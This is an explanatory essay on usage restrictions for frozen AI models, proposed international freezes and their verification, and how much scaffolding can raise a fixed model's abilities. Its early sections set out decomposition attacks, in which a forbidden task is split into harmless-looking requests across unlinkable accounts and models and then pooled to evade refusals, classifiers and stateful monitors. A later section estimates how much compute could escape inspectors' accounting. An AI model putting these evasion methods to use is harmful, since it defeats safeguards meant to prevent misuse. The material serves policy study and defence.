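# Usage restrictions on frozen AI models and the splitting of forbidden tasks into permitted parts

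## Frozen models, usage restrictions and the problem of split tasks

Some proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence would let people keep using existing models but forbid any use that makes AI systems more capable. Such a ban is a usage restriction, a rule on what people may use a model for. AI companies already restrict the use of their models for help with weapons or computer break-ins, for example, and enforce these rules with refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. All of these rules are difficult to enforce because a person can often divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, submit them separately and combine the answers. Researchers call this decomposition. What a freeze on AI development could achieve depends largely on how well usage restrictions withstand it.

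### Weights, training and inference

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Training needs far more equipment than inference. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips used for AI) to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it.

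A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change. Software developers use such models every day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, offers "snapshots" that let customers lock in one version of the model so its behaviour stays consistent.

Much else can change after a model's weights are frozen. The provider can put different safeguards around the same weights, as the AI company Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, as one set of weights under two sets of restrictions. Users can also write better software around a frozen model, for example for orchestration, in which a program or another model assigns subtasks to one or more models and assembles the results. And they can use a frozen model to help build a stronger one. Here, "capability advancement"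 means work that makes AI systems able to do more, whether through training, research or better surrounding software.

Who holds a model's weights matters as much as whether the weights change. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider controls, so the provider receives every request and can refuse it, record it or close the user's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Developers often train these models to refuse harmful requests, but modest further training removes the refusals, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). A usage restriction on an open-weight model therefore has little force unless somebody controls the chips that run it. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

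### Computing power, content and purpose

A rule on AI can restrict the computing power used to train a model, the content of the model's answers, or what people use the model for. Each restriction requires a different kind of checking.

Computing power is the most tangible of them, because inspectors would have buildings and hardware to look at. Barnett's regime would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips.

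A rule about content applies to the text itself. For example, if a rule forbids instructions for making a nerve agent, a reader who knows the subject can recognise a violation in the answer without knowing who asked for it.

The person asking determines the purpose of a task. A program that finds errors in a large table of data is the same whether a hospital runs it on patient records or an AI laboratory runs it on training data. Yet much of providers' terms concerns purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on how customers use its products and does not categorically exclude any industry.

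A freeze that permits inference ends up relying on rules about purpose. Barnett would allow inference on existing models on the ground that they are not "catastrophically dangerous", a term he defines broadly enough to include models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor. A model good enough at AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Barnett sees two remedies for this, either detecting prohibited workloads such as AI research or verifying that chips run only approved models. But the second gives no protection if the approved models can do the research. Somebody then has to tell permitted inference from forbidden inference on the same model, and the two differ only in what the work is for. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts research that contributes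 to frontier AI, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) envisages organisations that may serve existing models but not do such research, so both need a way to separate permitted uses of a model from forbidden ones.

Anthropic has tried to restrict the use of a commercial model, Fable 5, with filters against "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Other new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The company wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards. At first, the restriction on AI development weakened the model's answers without users being told. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic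 expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, that researchers protested within hours, and that the company then agreed to make the safeguard visible. One critic, the former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur, complained that the restriction would hamper people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied to such worries in the system card that the filters were narrow and should not affect most AI research. However, the card describes the filters as responding to topics, so they can only use a request's subject matter to enforce a rule about its purpose.

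### How providers enforce their rules

The oldest safeguard is training the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an idea of the current standard. On the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such training naturally applies to one conversation at a time, because the model has no access to earlier conversations unless the provider supplies a record of them. OpenAI has begun to loosen this limit. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports a stricter refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as high risk, and safer answers when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

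A second layer consists of filters, smaller AI systems usually called classifiers that check what goes into the model and what comes out. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a filter flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, which can give a malicious user less help. Filters that check less text are faster and cheaper to run. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain that a filter that needs only the request can finish while the main model is still processing it, so the user notices no delay, whereas a filter that waits for the answer must hold the text back or risk releasing part of it unchecked. Even so, designers have given filters somewhat more context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces separate checks on input and output with one that judges each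 stretch of output within its whole conversation. This catches answers that would look benign alone, but is about 50% more expensive to run than the previous system. A safeguard that judges each request or conversation alone, as all of these do, is called a *stateless filter*.

Providers also monitor accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that work alongside human reviewers and the option to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. OpenAI also runs detection after the event. A monitor that judges a request together with earlier ones, from the same account or from others, is a *stateful monitor*. Providers have been slow to make full use of stateful monitors. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2025 that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation, and in September 2026 OpenAI still listed the handling of context across conversations among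 its improvements for Astra. There are good reasons for the delay. A provider has to keep a customer's past conversations in order to search them, which raises questions of privacy and consent, and unrelated old questions can add up to a false alarm. Liao, Wang and colleagues raise both problems about their own monitor in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026).

### A robot in three questions

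Liao and colleagues also give a harmless example of a split task. Someone working on a robot asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. Suppose a rule forbade building robots.

The builder first asks which type of battery best survives repeated heavy loads, then how much turning force a motor needs to hold two kilograms at the end of a 30-centimetre arm (about six newton-metres), and finally how to correct a distance sensor that gives wrong readings in the cold. Neither the questions nor the answers mention a robot, and the questions are worded too differently for a search for similar wording to group them. Their shared purpose is visible only when they are read together, and such a purpose can be called *composite intent*.

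Other people ask the same questions. The owner of an electric bicycle asks about batteries, a physics student has the torque problem for homework, and somebody with a home weather station has trouble with a sensor. These are *matched benign requests*, which are ordinary users' requests for exactly what one part of a split task requires. If the provider blocks the torque question, it blocks the student along with the builder. A more intelligent filter would not help, since the two requests may be identical word for word and the answer is equally innocent in both cases.

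A stateful monitor has a better chance, but only if the builder uses one account. If the builder uses three accounts that the provider cannot connect, the provider's records might look exactly as they would if three strangers had each asked one question. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the group of requests that a service can link to each other from the group whose answers reach the same person. *Pooling*, or combining answers outside the provider's view, can make these two groups completely different.

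### Who is trying to get round the rule

The adversary that matters for a freeze is more capable than a hobbyist with a robot. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, introduced the basic version, an adversary with access to a capable model that refuses forbidden requests and a weaker one that does not. They observed that many forbidden tasks combine difficult but innocent parts with easy but objectionable ones. The adversary can give the difficult parts to the capable model and the objectionable parts to the weak one. This requires no jailbreak, and the capable model never produces a forbidden output, so even perfect refusal training would not prevent it. In Brown and colleagues' version, the weak model also divides the task and combines the answers. Sun and colleagues add several accounts and pooling.

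Put together, these assumptions describe a skilled adversary who holds a weaker unrestricted model, can open several accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. They also leave the adversary a real limitation. Somebody who could already do the whole task with the weaker model would gain little from the restricted one, and no rule on the restricted one would then make much difference. (There are exceptions. Brown and colleagues note that a hosted copy of the very same weights can still help an adversary if it runs a hundred times faster or comes with better tools.)

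These assumptions may make the adversary too strong. New accounts need new means of payment and verification, as Brown and colleagues point out, and constant switching between accounts may itself look suspicious. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators broke their work into plausible requests, and which Anthropic countered partly by banning the accounts. So account-level enforcement can work against capable people. But a ban on advancing AI would have to bind well-funded companies and perhaps governments, which could easily afford a few extra accounts, so the strong assumptions seem right for that use.

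A careless user, by contrast, asks for the forbidden thing outright or splits it up within one conversation or account. Sun and colleagues accept that a stateless filter is sufficient in principle against a direct request, and a stateful monitor may catch requests split in this way. A provider could therefore stop most rule-breakers and still fail to stop the few with the skill and resources to do the most with what they get.

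### Real help, and a tolerable cost

Whether a usage restriction can hold against a skilled adversary depends on whether splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts gives real help, and whether anyone can detect the intent behind the combined parts without placing an intolerable burden on everyone else.

Help in this sense is *uplift*, how much more a person achieves with the restricted model than with the unrestricted tools already to hand. For a set of tasks *T*, Brown and colleagues define it as

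$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where the first term is the share of tasks that the adversary completes with the guarded model's help and the second the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model manages 10 tasks in 100 and the combination manages 45, the uplift is 35 percentage points. A high success rate means little without the subtraction, because easy tasks yield to the weak model anyway.

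The burden of detection depends heavily on the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are splitting forbidden tasks. A monitor that catches all 100 but has a 1% false-positive rate will also flag roughly 10,000 innocent people. To limit this sort of burden, Sun and colleagues count a defence as acceptable only if it blocks at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

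Providers have had to find their own limits by experience. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knew that the biology filters would block legitimate work, and it defended the choice by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. By August 2026 it had cut blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but it still barred dual-use work (work that can serve both good and harmful ends) such as virology and toxicology. The limit on AI development drew protests although it affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, well below both of the ceilings that Sun and colleagues allow. Secrecy explains part of the anger, but the rule also covered the daily work of the people it affected, and a freeze on capability advancement would affect the same people.

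## What proposed freezes would forbid and what inspectors could check

Most calls to slow AI are a page or two long and leave the details for later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an entire agreement between states, with definitions, thresholds and inspection rules, and its wording gives the best idea of what a freeze would mean for people who use existing models. The earlier version is a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* revised it into an agreement led by the United States and China. Both are proposals, and MIRI concedes that the political will to adopt one does not yet exist.

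### How much training would remain legal

Both versions measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *Article IV* of the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international authority beforehand, and a run would normally count as approved if the authority did not respond within 30 days. The agreement uses the same thresholds but requires American and Chinese inspectors to be at the facility and consent in writing, and either side can refuse. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.

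Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. The upper limit is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would be illegal to train it again.

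People could still run existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the drafters accept that nobody can stop the use of those whose weights are public. They try to prevent large changes instead. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, which has a separate cap. An old model would therefore not be completely frozen. Its owner could adjust the weights with up to 10²² FLOP unsupervised, or up to 10²³ FLOP under supervision. Both versions also allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main limit.

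A limit on training computation does not stop progress by itself, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained under the cap (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The agreement's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. For this reason both versions also restrict research.

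### The article on research

Article VIII of the treaty covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers decentralised training, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international agency would class each line of research as either Banned or Controlled, and states would have to monitor Controlled research.

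The agreement narrows this to research that would "materially advance" towards artificial superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Improvements in training count if they would "significantly" increase capabilities towards that level or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. The agreement allows applied research and encourages it in fields such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

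The November version also introduced a whitelist of approved AI techniques. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors check the code before each run begins. The whitelist applies only to training runs, so it does not limit what people ask an existing model to do.

The drafters acknowledge that the text is unfinished. They describe their numbers as best guesses and worry that their definition of AI might include spellcheckers. When a reader asked online how the category of forbidden research could be made to work, one drafter replied that they did not have good answers about the details of the article and might spend a couple of months on it. For now, the text leaves most of the details to a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer questions about them and propose changes. A company with a borderline project would have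 to ask the division, because the text does not settle such cases. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundary of forbidden research for thirty days. The United States or China could veto the body's decisions.

### Calls to pause, and one wait that has begun

The AI industry's own texts are shorter and restrict much less. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as saying it expects that it would slow down or pause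 if other leading developers verifiably did the same and if there were systems to check that nobody was secretly racing ahead. Those systems have not been built, so the statement currently forbids nothing.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and it would not forbid any current use of AI.

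Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although progress would "still seem fast". In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

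The speed limit is a usage restriction on a finished model. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay that Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The 14-day wait and the training delay are voluntary commitments by one company. Everything else in these texts is a proposal or a request.

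### Three uses of a frozen model

The table compares how the four texts that contain an actual rule treat three uses of an existing model. Each entry gives the most natural reading of the text.

| Text | Status | Ordinary coding help | Better software around an unchanged model | Designing new training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Proposal | Permitted | Mostly permitted | Restricted |
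| Draft agreement | Proposal | Permitted | Unclear | Restricted if the gain is large |
| Amodei's legal speed limit | Proposal | Permitted | Unclear | New model must wait 60–90 days |
| Anthropic's own speed limit | Voluntary commitment | Permitted | Unclear | New model must wait 14 days |

Ordinary coding help is easy to classify when a programmer wants to repair an online shop's checkout page, but a request from a programmer at an AI company may look no different. The draft agreement forbids states to "assist" prohibited research, for example by hosting it or providing "controlled tools". On a strict reading, a state would be in breach if it let a hosted model repair an AI company's training software. A looser reading would let AI companies keep using such help freely. Anthropic faces a smaller version of this problem during its 14 days, because it has to decide which internal coding jobs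 count as work on the next model.

The treaty's wording leaves a gap for better software built around an unchanged model. Article II defines the methods used to create frontier models to exclude anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Under that definition, a program that lets a frozen model plan longer projects, check its own work and distribute jobs among copies of itself would be legal. The agreement repeats the definition, but its research article no longer relies on it, and the drafters' commentary on that article includes advances in inference algorithms in the progress that a ban would have to cover. Elsewhere, the drafters cite the "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in 2024, which do better when they spend more computation on an answer, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs.

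Using a model to design training methods is the clearest violation, since the research articles don't distinguish between work by a person and work by a machine. The treaty restricts any such improvement, while the agreement's reach depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Ten improvements that each make training 12% more efficient may all seem modest, but together they make it about three times as efficient, which is a year's progress at the rate the drafters cite. A research programme can thus be split into permitted parts on paper before anybody sends a request to a model. Amodei's speed limit only postpones such research, and it applies to the new model, so presumably the previous one could continue the work in the meantime.

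### Counting chip-hours

Inspectors could check the training limits by tracking computing power. They could use the number of chips in a facility to calculate how many chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) it can supply in a month, and the operator would have to explain how it used them.

The draft agreement provides several ways to test the explanation. The operator declares which jobs the chips ran. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the building, and instruments record its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Inspectors can also have a declared job rerun to check whether it gives the declared result. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

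Even very good accounts can leave a lot of computation unexplained. Take a facility with 10,000 chips over a month of 720 hours, and suppose that inspectors can account for 98% of the chip-hours. The facility has 7.2 million chip-hours, so the missing 2% is 144,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 40% of an H100's peak speed in standard half-precision arithmetic, the unexplained hours could have supplied

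$$144{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4\times10^{14} \approx 2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The compute in the missing hours is only a fifth of the limit for new models, so an operator would need about five months of similar gaps to secretly train a model above that limit. But it is twice the post-training cap for old models and twenty times the amount that requires approval. Inspectors would have to account for just over 99% of the total to be sure that the missing compute did not exceed the post-training cap, and about 99.9% to rule out an unreported run of 10²² FLOP.

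The result depends on the assumed speed. For their own calculation with 16 chips, the drafters assume lower-precision arithmetic at half the peak rate, which is about two and a half times as fast. At that speed, the same missing hours would come to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Some chips will have been idle or broken, so these figures are upper limits on what an operator could hide. The distribution of the gaps also matters. Two hundred chips that are missing from the accounts for a whole month look much more like a secret project than ten thousand chips that are each unaccounted for about half an hour a day.

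### Telling training from inference

To account for a chip-hour, inspectors also need to know what kind of work the chip did. They can look at the connections between chips, because training and inference load them differently. Chips that train a large model together must repeatedly exchange the adjustments they make to its weights. During inference, separate groups of chips can answer separate requests, so much less data has to travel between the groups.

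The draft agreement would let its technical body limit the bandwidth between chips, which is how much data they can exchange per second. With slow enough cables, a facility could serve an existing model to many users but could not train a large new one in any reasonable time. Inspectors could check this limit without trusting the operator's declaration or reading anybody's data. The body could also cap the speed of the chips or the numerical precision of their calculations.

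These limits depend on the algorithms in use. If somebody found a way to train well over slow connections, slow cables would be a much weaker safeguard, which is one reason both drafts restrict research into decentralised training. Even today, training and inference are not fully separate. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the best ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the learning step changes the weights. The drafters acknowledge "various nuances" of this sort but consider it feasible to detect large training runs. This seems plausible with inspectors on site, slow cables and good records.

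### What proof of inference leaves out

If the checks worked perfectly, inspectors could prove that every chip in a facility ran only an approved model with fixed weights, on the declared inputs, and returned the declared outputs. They would then know what kind of computation took place but nothing about its purpose.

Two customers might each send the approved model a thousand requests of similar length. One is a school that wants exam questions, and the other is a company comparing orders in which to show a new model its training examples. Both sets of requests use about the same electricity and network traffic, and both pass when inspectors rerun them. The forbidden step comes later, when the company uses the answers, perhaps on a small cluster that nobody monitors.

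Inspectors could read the requests, but the drafters want verification methods narrow enough to keep inspectors away from military secrets and users' private data. Even an inspector who read every request would still have to recognize that requests as innocent as the robot builder's were parts of a forbidden task.

The drafters write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft agreement depends on stopping development before models become good at AI research. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to matter. If a model could automate much of AI development, they write, a freeze would also have to control inference, with "more invasive measures", and verification might become impossible. Fifteen months later, Anthropic imposed a wait on itself because it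 expects its new models to help build their successors. A freeze that started now would probably need controls that the draft agreement does not contain.

The agreement would also let states look for forbidden research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. Each country could face up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. The drafters consider this manageable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. But if a widely available frozen model can supply much of the skill, many more people could do the research, and interviews with a few thousand experts would miss most of them.

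The whitelist offers better protection, because it catches a forbidden training method when somebody uses it. Inspectors can spot an unfamiliar technique in the code of a proposed training run without knowing which requests produced it, and the drafters would treat the technique as evidence of forbidden research. To escape the check, a developer would have to hide the training run, keep it below 10²² FLOP or disguise the technique. This is a real obstacle to using forbidden research to train a large new model, but it does not prevent improvements to the software around an old model, which require no training run.

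### How long an agreement could last

A freeze also has to last long enough to be useful. MIRI's agreement has no fixed end date and requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. Finke recommends only four months, arguing that a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in about that time and members should be free to respond. Secret cheating is harder to deal with than open withdrawal, and it becomes more tempting as countries acquire more chips.

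The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power goes on doubling every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same. However, if the follower secretly resumes research later in the pause, it has more chips to do it with and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. In Gan's main example this takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. (The first figure is longer than the six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as it draws level.)

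The catch-up time is also the time that the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. Gan calculates how much monitoring is necessary to make cheating unattractive. Let *w* be the response time in months and *m* the average rate per month at which monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance of exposure in time is then 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A country receives a payoff of *C* if both comply, *B* if it cheats successfully and *R* if both race, which is also what happens if the other side catches it and restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

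$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\,\ln\frac{B-R}{C-R}.$$

Gan sets the payoffs at 2.5, 3.2 and 1, which makes the logarithm about 0.383. With a response time of 12 months, the necessary rate is 0.032 exposures per month. At that rate, the chance of catching a cheat in time is only 32%, so about two in three attempts would still succeed. That chance is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it would not reassure anyone who regards a single success as a catastrophe.

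As the response time shrinks, more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that one unit of monitoring costs each country 27, so neither would pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 exposures per month. At that rate, the response time must be at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the necessary monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

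Different assumptions move the date a long way:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the countries would never agree in the first place.
- A two-month delay between discovering a cheat and responding brings the date forward to month 10.9. So does computing power that doubles every three months instead of six.
- A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, could catch up in 4.4 months at the start. With monitoring at its baseline cost, no agreement would be possible.
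- A verified promise to match the leader's safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces a false accusation and that the leader always has 12 months in which its own secret advance could be exposed. If this period also shrinks, the date can fall to month 12.4. Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes its frozen models. In the main example, a leader overtaken during the pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

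The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast, but the mechanism behind it is credible. More computing power makes it quicker to break out of a freeze, whatever the exact payoffs. This is a serious problem for long pauses such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would stop in 2035 and resume in 2040. MIRI's agreement contains a partial remedy that Gan leaves out. Its governing council could limit the annual production of AI chips, and slower growth in computing power would give both sides more time.

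Gan also assumes that countries which comply make no progress. But some of the inference that a freeze permits might advance AI without any secret training run, so the follower could narrow the gap while accounting correctly for all its chips. Governments might try to monitor for such work too, but research spread over thousands of ordinary requests would be expensive to find, and in Gan's example doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent an agreement.

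## How far frozen models can advance capability without retraining

A ban on advancing AI capabilities would still cover many activities even if nobody changed a model's weights again. Better software around a frozen model, or more computing time, can bring immediate gains without a training run. Research done with a frozen model could bring much larger gains, but only once somebody trains a new model, so a limit on training computation delays them.

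### One set of weights, two scores

The clearest recent measurement of how much a frozen model can gain without retraining comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal by trial. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and, with the same weights, 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

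The two setups differ in what information the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long. On the games it solved in both setups, GPT-6 Astra worked about 3.7 times as fast in the adapted setup and used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

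More reasoning effort also helped, but only where memory was poor. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level, including "none".

OpenAI had discovered the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings tripled the score on the public games and cut the model's output to a sixth of its previous length.

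| Model | Standard setup | Changed setup | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | Two memory settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% | Supervising software by Nvidia |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Memory features from OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Memory features from OpenAI |

The evidence for Claude Opus 5 is weaker than the rest. It comes from SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), which contains machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch report and omits the names of the games Nvidia used. If the result holds for the same kind of games, it is the most relevant of the four results to a freeze, because an outside company rather than the model's developer wrote the software.

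### Agents that write their own tools

A frozen model can improve the software built around it. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands, and had it rewrite its own code. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, let the model propose a change to that agent's code, tested the result on programming tasks and kept it if it still worked. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

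Many of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as finer tools for viewing and editing files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The improved agents also did better when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different model, so the improvements were not specific to one set of weights. But the system chose its variants by their scores on the same kind of task used for the final results. Programming is also unusually well suited to this method, since an agent that gets better at programming gets better at rewriting itself.

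By 2026, a strong model could do some of this within a single game. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let the model run its own code, and the model built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then one to fight and one to predict patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Other gains come largely from spending more. ARC Prize (2025) describes "refinement loops", in which a program has a model try an answer, check it and try again. The company Poetiq used such a loop to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Limiting the chips available for inference would restrain this kind of progress, but would do little against the memory settings, which made the model both better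 and cheaper.

The hardware can be modest. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on one workstation graphics card for nine hours, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agents tested guesses about each game with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. They did not train on the test games. Still, the model was not quite frozen. To fit it on the card, Frieder removed parts of it and stored the rest at lower precision, then used some further training to limit the damage. One of the two selected submissions for each test also used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training would count as post-training under a strict freeze. Everything else in the system would be legal under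 MIRI's draft treaty, and one card is far too small to draw the attention of the treaty's inspectors.

### What a higher score does not show

The jump from 70.3% to 100% is better read as mostly restoring ability the model already had than as an advance made without training. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them with it available. The standard test setup removes that access, and the adapted setup mostly restores it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize excludes such provider-specific features from its standard test to keep the comparison between companies fair. That is a good reason, but a regulator who used the standard score to decide whether a frozen model was safe to leave in use would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

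New weights still matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup less than two months later. With better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, where OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Better software might raise the older model's score much further, as Nvidia's seems to have done for Claude Opus 5. Nobody can tell in advance from a model's weights how capable such software could make it, which is a problem for any rule that approves a model once and never reviews it again.

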